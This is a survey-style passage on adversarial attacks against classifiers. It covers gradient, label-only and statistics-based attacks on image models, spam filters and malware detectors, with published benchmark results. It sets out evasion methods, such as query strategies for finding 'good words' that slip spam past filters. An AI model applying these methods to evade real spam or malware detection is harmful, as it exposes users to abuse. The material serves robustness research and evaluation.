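λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + exp(F(x + δ))),

and the other chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to 1. The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no question of whether the class has changed, but the second player uses the real answer. If the current image keeps its class, λ₂ goes up, and if the class has changed, λ₂ comes down. This is their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD. The "primal" variable is the change and the "dual" variables are the weights.

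Gradient steps on the size term work well for ℓ2 but badly for some other norms, as Carlini and Wagner found with ℓ∞. Only the largest entry of δ affects ‖δ‖∞, so a gradient step reduces that entry but lets another of almost equal size grow past it, and the search oscillates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a cap τ, and lowered τ by 10% whenever all the entries were below it.

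Matyasko and Chau's second attack, PDPGD, has a more general remedy. It takes a gradient step on the classification loss alone, then applies a proximal operator, a formula that finds the best trade-off between staying near the new point and having a small norm. Take the change (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), with a strength of 0.2 for the first three norms and 0.02 for ℓ0:

| Norm | What the operator does | Result |
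|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Shortens the whole change by 0.2 | (0.33, −0.20, 0.07) |
| ℓ1 | Moves every entry 0.2 towards zero, stopping at zero | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | Trims the largest entries to a common level, removing 0.2 in total | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) |
| ℓ0 | Deletes entries smaller than √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 | (0.5, −0.3, 0) |

The ℓ∞ operator acts on all the large entries together, which stops the oscillation. It adds negligible computation compared with a pass through the network.

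Matyasko and Chau tested the attacks on three datasets and four norms. Theirs had the lowest average robust accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, but they ran it from as many as 100 random starting points. Their ℓ2 results on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes allow a comparison at similar computation, since one start of PDGD took 5,127 seconds for 1,000 images and DDN took 3,703. On the undefended model, the average change was 0.39 for PDGD and 0.40 for DDN. On one adversarially trained model it was 2.17 for PDGD and 2.28 for DDN, and on the other it was 3.56 for both attacks. PDGD's average changes were therefore at most about 5% smaller than DDN's in this comparison.

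### Counting altered entries

The ℓ0 norm is the hardest to use with gradients. It counts the nonzero entries of the perturbation, so it jumps by one when an entry leaves zero and then stays constant. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

Carlini and Wagner reduce the number of changed pixels by elimination. They run their ℓ2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, and fix it at its original value. They repeat this until the attack fails. To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiply its change by the loss gradient at that pixel. When they instead eliminated the pixel with the smallest change, the final attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels. Elimination is greedy, so a smaller set of pixels may exist even when no remaining pixel can be dropped.

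PDPGD sets small entries of the perturbation to zero at every step, but they can become nonzero again later. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, it changed an average of 2.9 pixels with 100 starts and 3.2 with ten. CornerSearch, which samples combinations of influential pixels without using gradients, changed 4.0.

*σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth function that has a useful gradient. A common function of this type is

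Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, an entry of 0.5 contributes 0.996, an entry of 0.1 contributes 0.91, one of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unaltered entry contributes nothing. The sum is therefore close to the number of substantial alterations. Its slope is steepest for entries of about 0.018 and almost flat for large ones, so a gradient step mostly pushes small alterations back to zero and leaves the large ones alone. A smaller σ makes the count more accurate but confines the useful slope to a narrower range of values.

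The attack switches between two goals. While the image keeps its class, gradient steps lower the classification loss. Once the class has changed, they reduce the approximate count until the image crosses back, and then the attack returns to lowering the loss.

### Steps, starting points and settings

The table lists what each attack needs. The step counts come from the papers' own tests and are for one image and one starting point.

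| Attack | Sizes it can minimise | Steps | Starting point | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | up to 10,000 for each c | Original image or random points nearby | Range of c, step size |
| DDN | ℓ2 | 100 to 1,000 | Original image | First radius, γ, step size |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | Original image or one from another class | Step size, γ |
| ALMA | Any differentiable distance | 100 or 1,000 | Original image | Size of first step, smoothing |
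| PDGD and PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 500, plus 500 to refine the best result | Random points near the original | Step size |

In the ALMA tests, Rony and colleagues ran four of these attacks on the same models. For each dataset, the table shows the geometric mean of the median ℓ2 changes for three models.

| Attack | Gradient computations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 7,000 to 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
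| DDN | 100 / 1,000 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| FMN | 100 / 1,000 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| ALMA | 100 / 1,000 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.35 |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the median perturbation size for the Carlini–Wagner attack on either dataset, but reduced it by 2% to 8% for the other three attacks.

An average success rate can hide near-total failure on one model. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack had a geometric mean success rate of 40% over four models. It fooled only 3% of images on one heavily defended model, so its rate on the others must have been far higher. ALMA with 1,000 steps succeeded on every image for all four models.

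The ranking also depends on the norm. For ℓ1 changes on ImageNet, FMN's median perturbation size with 1,000 steps was 7.6 and ALMA's was 12.1, but FMN failed on 6% of images and ALMA on none. A user who wants a typical distance would prefer FMN, while one who needs an adversarial example for every image would prefer ALMA.

Each of these papers introduces an attack and reports that it does well, so small differences between their results deserve little weight. *AttackBench* tested more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, and very few attacks outperformed all the others. The tests also revealed implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

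### How much tuning changes the distance

An attack's settings can matter more than the choice of attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* measures this by tuning each attack both separately for each image, keeping the best of 10 to 16 runs, and with one setting for the whole dataset. The median ℓ2 changes below are for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with at least 1,000 forward passes per run. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original.

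| Attack | Best setting for each image | One setting for all | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 28% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 17% |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 10% |

With individual tuning, the five attacks' medians are within 10% of one another. With a shared setting, the worst medians are 30% larger than the best. Some of the increase comes from having fewer runs to choose from, but that applies to every attack, and DDN's results barely worsened.

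FMN is less stable for sparse changes. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, its median ℓ0 change rose from 9 pixels to 33 under a shared setting. The Brendel–Bethge attack's median rose much more, from 8 pixels to 152.

Individual tuning takes many runs per image. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) instead tunes FMN once for each model. It makes FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, which gives 12 configurations, and runs 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation on each to look for settings that minimise the median ℓ∞ change. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try.

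They then ran the tuned attacks on 1,000 new images for each of 12 defended models. They did not report a median distance for the untuned attack, but the change in robust accuracy shows how the distances moved. Compared with standard FMN, the top-ranked configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points on nine CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points on three ImageNet models at 4/255. On the model with the largest drop, robust accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.6%, so for about 4% of that model's images, untuned FMN had reported a distance above 8/255 when a smaller successful change existed.

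Tuning changed how FMN compared with APGD, the fixed-budget method that MALT also uses. Untuned FMN was weaker than the better of two APGD versions on all 12 models, leaving higher robust accuracy. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they count the best of three tuned configurations, chosen after seeing the test results. The configuration that ranked first in tuning won on four, tied on one and lost on four, so the tuned attack is about as strong as APGD on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it won on all three models.

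The choice of loss also mattered. The top-ranked configuration on all nine CIFAR-10 models used the DLR loss, while standard FMN uses the plain logit margin. For each model, the median size of the change differed by less than 3% among the three best tuned configurations.

On one ImageNet model, the two medians differed by 26%, from 0.0124 to 0.0157, but some of that gap may be noise from small tuning batches. A median of 0.0124 would mean that more than half the images were within 4/255 (0.0157) of the boundary, but on the test images the same configuration left 60% farther away than that.

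Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, about 35 times as long as a single FMN run on a batch of 128 images. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per model, regardless of how many images the attacker later tests.

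## Finding the boundary from predicted labels alone

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label for each input it submits, without gradients or scores. Many commercial services return only this label. A single label doesn't give the distance or direction to the boundary, but any line between two inputs with different labels must cross it, and the search can start from that crossing.

### Halving a line

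The attacker first needs one misclassified input, at any distance from the original. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and any image of the target class works for a targeted one. The attacker then queries the midpoint between the two inputs, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. If the inputs start 10 apart, ten halvings leave an interval of 10/1,024, or about 0.01. The attacker keeps the misclassified end of that interval.

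*Boundary on the Table* (2025), an attack on structured data, starts without a misclassified input. It makes increasingly large random changes to the input until the predicted label changes, then bisects the line between the last input that kept the original label and the first that changed it.

Halving finds only one point where one line crosses the boundary. In the earlier linear example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the original input is (3, 4) and the nearest boundary point is at distance 4. An attacker who starts from (−7, 4), at distance 10, finds the crossing near (−3.67, 4), at distance 6.67. To get closer to the original input, the attack has to move along the boundary.

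### Random steps

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, do this by trial and error. Their Boundary Attack repeats three steps:

1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original. Its length is a fraction δ of that distance.
2. Query the new point, and discard it if it has the original label.
3. Otherwise move it towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance, and keep the result if it is still misclassified.

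If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways steps stay on the misclassified side. The attack therefore shrinks δ when that share falls well below half and enlarges it otherwise. It adjusts ε in a similar way and has converged when ε shrinks to zero.

Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared change per entry. Converted to ℓ2, their untargeted results are:

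| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Passes through the ResNet-50 per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 32,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1,200,000 |

The Boundary Attack matched the gradient attacks of its time, including DeepFool, but it needed over a million queries per image. Later attacks found much smaller changes than DeepFool did, so matching DeepFool is a weak result.

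Saturation does not affect an attack that uses only predicted labels, because rescaling the logits leaves every label the same. Defensive distillation made the fast gradient sign method fail completely, but it raised the Boundary Attack's median perturbation only from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating the normal

The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those labels too. At a boundary point, HopSkipJump draws B random directions u of length 1 and queries a point a small distance δ away in each. It sets φ to 1 if the point is misclassified and to −1 if it has the original label, then computes

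(1/B) Σ φ_b u_b.

Multiplying by φ reverses the directions that led back to the original class. If the boundary is flat, all B directions then point to the misclassified side. Their components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel and their components along the normal add up, so the average approximates the normal's direction.

The attack takes a step in this direction, then runs a binary search along the line back to the original input to find the boundary. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new point is misclassified. With an exact normal, the distance in the linear example falls from 6.67 to 4.47, 4.15 and then 4.06 over three rounds.

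Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal goes to zero. In the limit, the perturbation therefore meets the boundary at a right angle, but a boundary point can satisfy this condition without being the nearest one to the input.

Estimated normals are far from exact. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive the accuracy for q mutually perpendicular random directions and d input entries. When every label correctly identifies its side of a flat boundary, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true normal averages

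(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d.

HopSkipJump begins with 100 directions per estimate. The resulting estimate is typically 82 degrees off the true direction for a CIFAR-10 image and 89 degrees off for an ImageNet image with 150,528 entries. Even with 10,000 directions, an ImageNet estimate would be 78 degrees off. These estimates still help because they point slightly towards the misclassified side and their sideways errors partly cancel over many rounds.

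These are the median ℓ2 changes that Chen and colleagues reported for two ResNets:

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
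| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump was much more efficient, but 0.84 is still about nine times SuperDeepFool's median on an ordinarily trained ImageNet network. (The two tests used different images, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

HopSkipJump also works on models that have no gradient. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. With the rounding threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was at 5 after 25,000.

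### Treating the boundary as flat

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) builds on the finding that decision boundaries near images are mostly flat, so the shortest ℓ2 change should run along the boundary's normal. It estimates the normal from predicted labels, then starts from the original image and moves in the estimated direction until the label changes. It then estimates the normal again at the new boundary point. In the linear example, a single exact estimate of the normal gives the true distance of 4.

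The earlier curve y = r + κt²/2 shows when this works on a curved boundary. At a point a small distance t to the side, the normal tilts by about κt. A line from the origin in that direction meets the curve about −κrt to the side, so each round multiplies the sideways error by about −κr. With r = 2 and κ = 0.25, an error of 0.4 becomes −0.2 and then 0.1. With κ = 1, the error doubles in size each round, even though the nearest boundary point is straight ahead.

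Rahmati and colleagues proved that GeoDA converges to the minimal ℓ2 change if κr is below 1, where κ bounds the boundary's curvature and r is the true distance to the boundary. The excess distance then shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Their proof also assumes a starting direction close enough to the right one and exact boundary normals, which would take unlimited queries to estimate.

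When queries are limited, a poor estimate of the normal affects GeoDA more than HopSkipJump, because GeoDA replaces its direction every round instead of adjusting it. If the boundary is flat and lies at a shortest distance r from the input, GeoDA reaches it at distance r/c, where c is the cosine between the estimated and true normals. With 1,000 random directions on an ImageNet image, c is about 0.065, so the perturbation is about 15 times as long as it needs to be, and more rounds of the same size would not fix this.

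GeoDA has two remedies. It spends more queries on later rounds, about 41% more each time with the paper's settings. It can also restrict the random directions to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions. Rahmati and colleagues reported these median ℓ2 changes for 350 ImageNet images:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
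| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, smooth directions | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump is less certain than it appears from the table. Chen and colleagues' own medians for HopSkipJump (9.75, 2.30 and 0.84) are lower than those for GeoDA with all directions at every query count, though they were measured on different images. The GeoDA paper's appendix also gives 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06 as the results for 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so it is unclear how many queries those results took.

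### Measuring curvature with labels

A later attack, CGBA, searches along a semicircle whose ends are the original input and the current boundary point. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains both points and the estimated normal. If the boundary is straight in that plane, its closest point to the original is on the semicircle, because an angle drawn in a semicircle is a right angle. As *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out, the semicircle always crosses the boundary, whatever the boundary's curvature, because its two ends have different labels.

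*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) adds an estimate of the boundary's curvature. The semicircular search leaves two known boundary points in the plane, the old one and the new one. Many circles pass through both, and each has its own closest point to the original input. These closest points form a curve. A binary search along that curve finds where it crosses the real boundary, and the circle whose closest point lies at the crossing gives the estimated curvature.

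Knowing the curvature helped only slightly. Sun ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries each. Turning three quarters of the way to the circle's closest point gave a mean ℓ2 change of 62.78, compared with 63.91 for CGBA-H, a version of CGBA for targeted attacks. Turning all the way gave the smallest mean change after 250 queries but a larger one than CGBA-H after 1,000, because it sometimes led to a local minimum.

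The measurements are more useful than the attack. Sun's estimate is the curvature multiplied by the current distance, close to the κr in GeoDA's condition. Its geometric mean was about 0.5 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet at distances below 10. It was about 9 for targeted attacks, so treating the boundary as flat makes much less sense there. For targeted attacks at distances of 30 to 40, it was about 26 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 1.2 to 2.2 for three adversarially trained ones. This agrees with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

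These estimates are rough because each covers a single plane, which depends on the estimated normal. On CIFAR-10, increasing the initial number of queries used to estimate the normal from 10 to 40 lowered the mean from about 6.0 to 4.4.

### Stronger attacks since 2025

Xu and colleagues treat the distance to the boundary as a function of direction alone. Their attack, ARS-OPT, tests whether a slight turn shortens this distance by querying the point at the current distance in the new direction. If that point is still misclassified, the boundary is closer that way. ARS-OPT estimates a slope from many such answers and adds momentum, so earlier steps influence the next turn. Their proof that this speeds up convergence assumes the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which is not generally true for a neural network.

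They compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks, Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. The table gives mean ℓ2 changes for untargeted attacks. The last three attacks draw their random directions from a smaller space, and QEBA is essentially HopSkipJump with that restriction.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 queries | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
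| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |

The smaller space accounts for much of the improvement, cutting HopSkipJump's mean at 10,000 queries from 11.65 to 3.66 on Inception-v4. The effect of momentum was mixed. Sign-OPT, a similar attack without momentum, reached 8.79 on Inception-v4 and 9.90 on Swin. ARS-OPT-S, which uses both momentum and the smaller space, had the lowest mean in targeted attacks on Swin, at 3.79 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.91 for QEBA and 12.75 for HopSkipJump.

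A version that also uses gradients from two substitute models reached 3.23 on Swin in 10,000 untargeted queries. It needs more than labels, and its performance depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the target.

### What a failing search looks like

An attacker can plot the smallest distance found so far against the number of queries. The curve never rises, and its shape helps identify what has gone wrong.

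If the attack has had too few queries, the curve of perturbation size against queries is still falling when the budget runs out. HopSkipJump's median perturbation size on ImageNet fell by more than half between 5,000 and 20,000 queries and had not settled after 25,000. The curve can also level off before the attack has converged. The Boundary Attack's median barely moved between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then fell to less than a tenth of that level by 20,000.

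With a poor starting point, the curve begins high and falls slowly, or levels off above the curves from other starts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, point out that random starting directions often lead to distant parts of the boundary and are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries. Targeted attacks are especially prone to poor starts because they usually begin from an arbitrary image of the target class. Chen and colleagues suspected that such starts trapped some of their targeted runs in bad local minima. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, uses reference images of the target class to search for a diverse set of starting directions.

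When the attack estimates the normal too far from the boundary, the curve levels off even though a smaller perturbation exists. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so a random step of length 0.1 typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 0.00026. After ten halvings of a line of length 10, the starting point for these steps may be 0.01 from the boundary, nearly 40 times that change. Almost every query then returns the same label, and the estimate is noise. Sixteen halvings would bring the starting point within about 0.00015 of the boundary.

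This problem is visible in the labels, which should split about evenly near a flat boundary. Query points that are too far away also fail. Rahmati and colleagues found that with very large random changes, every point was misclassified. HopSkipJump sets the precision of the halving and the distance to the query points according to the number of input entries. It also subtracts the average label before estimating the normal, which reduces the noise when the split is uneven.

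A search stuck on one part of the boundary also produces a flat curve, but the labels split evenly and extra queries do not help. Only new starting points can reveal a closer part of the boundary. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different minima about equally far from the image, so either was an acceptable answer.

No number of restarts guarantees finding the nearest point. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues explain in *Classifier Evasion* that a connected region can have many local minima that local search and halving cannot reliably avoid, and that a separate misclassified region could lie arbitrarily close to the input without the search ever finding it. Even when the region the attacker wants to reach is convex, the number of queries needed by the best method they knew of grows as the fifth power of the number of entries.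 For a CIFAR-10 image, that power is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

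## Changes built from statistics of the whole dataset

An attacker can also ignore the boundary near an input and choose changes based on what is typical of each class. If a word is common in ordinary email and rare in spam, adding it to a spam message should make the message look more legitimate. This reasoning relies on a marginal probability, the probability of a feature value averaged over everything else that varies. Marginal probabilities are easy to collect, but a change based on them can move a given input away from the boundary.

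### Two correlated features

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common and each input has two features. Within each class, the features have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so they tend to be high together or low together. Class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (1, 0.8).

Taken separately, both features are higher in B. Based on feature 2 alone, the probability of B is 42% when the feature is 0 and 62% when it is 1. An attacker who knows only these marginal probabilities would raise both features to turn an A into a B.

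The most accurate classifier also uses the correlation. If Σ is the covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the normal to its boundary is

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0.8) ≈ (1.47, −0.53).

The weight on feature 2 is negative because, among inputs with the same feature 1, those from class B have a slightly lower feature 2 on average. When feature 1 equals x₁, the expected value of feature 2 is 0.9x₁ in class A and 0.8 + 0.9(x₁ − 1) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1 in class B. If feature 1 stays at 0 and feature 2 rises from 0 to 1, the probability of B falls from 37% to 26%.

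The boundary is the line 2.8x₁ − x₂ = 1. From the mean of class A, the options are:

| Change | Lands at | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Along the normal | (0.317, −0.113) | 0.336 |
| Raise feature 1 only | (0.357, 0) | 0.357 |
| Along the difference between the means | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.640 |
| Raise feature 2 only | never reaches the boundary | |

The path to the boundary along the mean difference is about 1.9 times as long as the shortest path. As with GeoDA's estimated normals, this ratio is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the true normal, which is 58 degrees here.

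The result depends on the classifier. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it is built from their marginal probabilities. It would use the weights (1, 0.8), and the mean difference is the shortest path to its boundary, so marginal probabilities are enough to attack it.

### Good words against spam filters

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this kind of attack on two filters. One used naive Bayes, which gives each word the weight

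log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

The other was a maximum entropy filter, here the same as logistic regression, which learns all its weights together to predict the label. Both filters add up the weights of a message's words and features and compare the total with a threshold, so their decision boundaries are flat.

They trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. They then scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

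In the first experiments the attacker had no access to the filter and chose words in one of three ways:

- random words from a dictionary
- the most frequent words in a body of ordinary English
- the words with the highest ratio of frequency in ordinary English to frequency in a public archive of spam.

The table shows how many added words the median blocked message would need. Some figures are extrapolations because they exceed the length of the word list.

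| Words | Source | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dictionary | −132 | −555 |
| Frequent | Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| | Usenet posts | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio | Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| | Usenet posts | 257 | 149 |

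The negative numbers mean that random words made a message look more like spam. Spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so the filters had learned to treat such words as a sign of spam. Frequent words helped, but 845 to 2,110 of them were needed. Frequency-ratio words worked much better, especially against naive Bayes, which computes its weights in nearly the same way.

The best source of words against one filter was the worst against the other. An attack needed 112 added words from Reuters or 257 from Usenet to beat naive Bayes, and 735 from Reuters or 149 from Usenet to beat maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek don't explain the reversal. It may have happened because the maximum entropy filter's training penalises large weights, which keeps the weights of rare words small, and the Usenet list contained only common words. An attacker without access to the filter can't know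 which list to use.

### Finding good words near the boundary

Lowd and Meek next let the attacker send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. Adding one word to an ordinary spam message reveals little, because a message that scores 1 above the threshold stays blocked even if the word has a helpful weight of −0.02. The attacker therefore first looks for a message right next to the boundary:

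1. Start with one legitimate message and one spam message.
2. Remove words from the legitimate message that the spam doesn't contain, one at a time, then add words from the spam.
3. Stop as soon as the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

In the simpler attack, called First-N, the attacker adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that is just barely spam. If the filter lets the message through, the word counts as good. The attacker stops after finding n good words.

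Best-N also ranks the words. It finds spammy words by adding words to the barely legitimate version, then adds one spammy word and one good word together to the barely-spam version. The filter accepts the message only if the good word outweighs the spammy one. For example, if the barely-spam message scores 0.01 above the threshold and the spammy word has weight 0.05, only good words with weights below −0.06 will make the filter accept it. Each spammy word splits the good words into a stronger and a weaker group, and the attacker keeps narrowing the list until the n strongest remain.

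Both attacks can fail if the one word that separates the two starting messages has a very large weight, because the barely-spam message may then be too far from the boundary for most good words to show any effect. Lowd and Meek say this is rare, and the attacker can start again from another pair.

They ran each attack 100 times on each filter. The table gives the number of words needed to get half the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

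| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Querying near the boundary reduced the number of words needed to about 30 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. The gain is larger than the table shows, because the first row is for an attacker who happened to pick the best of the four sources for each filter.

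The more accurate filter was also easier to defeat with queries. The word most helpful to an attacker had a weight of −0.63 in this filter, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes, so a few well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. A stronger penalty on large weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but the filter remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

This attack produces a list of words that works on almost any spam. It doesn't look for the smallest change to one message, which Lowd and Meek studied separately as the minimal adversarial cost. The same list works across messages because the filters are linear, so a word has the same weight in every message and test results from near one point of the boundary apply everywhere.

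Later studies found that adding a single word to a message can make a spam filter much less accurate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), adding one good word to each spam message raised the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed from 19% to 50%. Gu, Xie and colleagues (2021) report in *Marginal Attacks of Generating Adversarial Examples for Spam Filtering* that one added word lowered a naive Bayes filter's accuracy from 93.6% to 55.8% and a decision tree's from 100% to 1.51%. They used text messages, where one word has more effect than in a long email.

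A word's effect on a neural network's output can depend on the words around it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes two ways to score words for attacks on such filters. In the first, the attacker submits each word alone and records the spam score, which takes one query per word and gives a list that works for any message. In the second, the attacker replaces a word within a particular message and records how the score changes. This captures the context but requires a new query for every word of every message.

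### Boundaries tilted away from the class means

How far off is the mean difference for a trained classifier? Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, measured the angle between a linear classifier's normal and the line through the two class means. If the boundary passes midway between the means, each mean lies at a distance of

½ · (distance between the means) · cos(angle).

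The boundary is farthest from both means when the angle is zero, and its distance from them falls towards zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

The boundary can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin give an example with Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions. If the line through the class means runs along the high-variance direction, the same tilt cuts each mean's distance from the boundary by 84%.

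Tilting the boundary sometimes makes the classifier more accurate. In the example with two correlated features, the difference between the features varies much less than their sum, and the best boundary uses that low-variance direction. Its error rate is 30.4%, compared with 32.0% for a boundary perpendicular to the line joining the two means, but it is also closer to each mean, at a distance of 0.34 instead of 0.64.

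Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, varying how strongly training penalised large weights. With the strongest penalty, the angle between the difference of the class means and the shortest path to the boundary was about 4 degrees, so a path along the mean difference was almost the shortest. With the weakest penalty, the angle was about 83 degrees, which would make that path about eight times as long as the shortest one. Accuracy on new digits was highest at intermediate penalties, so the largest angle came from overfitting.

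They suggest that overfitting causes a similar tilt in deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers.

### Shifting inputs by the difference in class means

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used the mean difference as an attack. They moved every 3 towards the average 7 and every 7 towards the average 3, by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The attacker needs labelled examples and the class of each input, but no access to the model.

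| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The attack did well against the first three models and poorly against the convolutional one. Even for the linear model, the cosine between its weights and the mean difference was only 0.55, so the distance to the boundary along the mean difference was about 1.8 times the shortest distance. A perturbation of size 4 is also large. On the full ten-digit task, Tramèr and colleagues found that a fully connected network's boundary was on average only 1.64 away along the gradient for each image.

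When a version of the attack aimed at a chosen class used an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 on all ten digits, accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional one.

Their tests on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection, allow a comparison between changes of similar size. Shifts along the mean difference altered fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features on average, and a neural network then misclassified 28% of apps. Using the network's gradients to choose up to 10 features separately for each app made it misclassify 89%. The 89% figure includes every app for which any of several sets of features succeeded, so the gap is somewhat too large.

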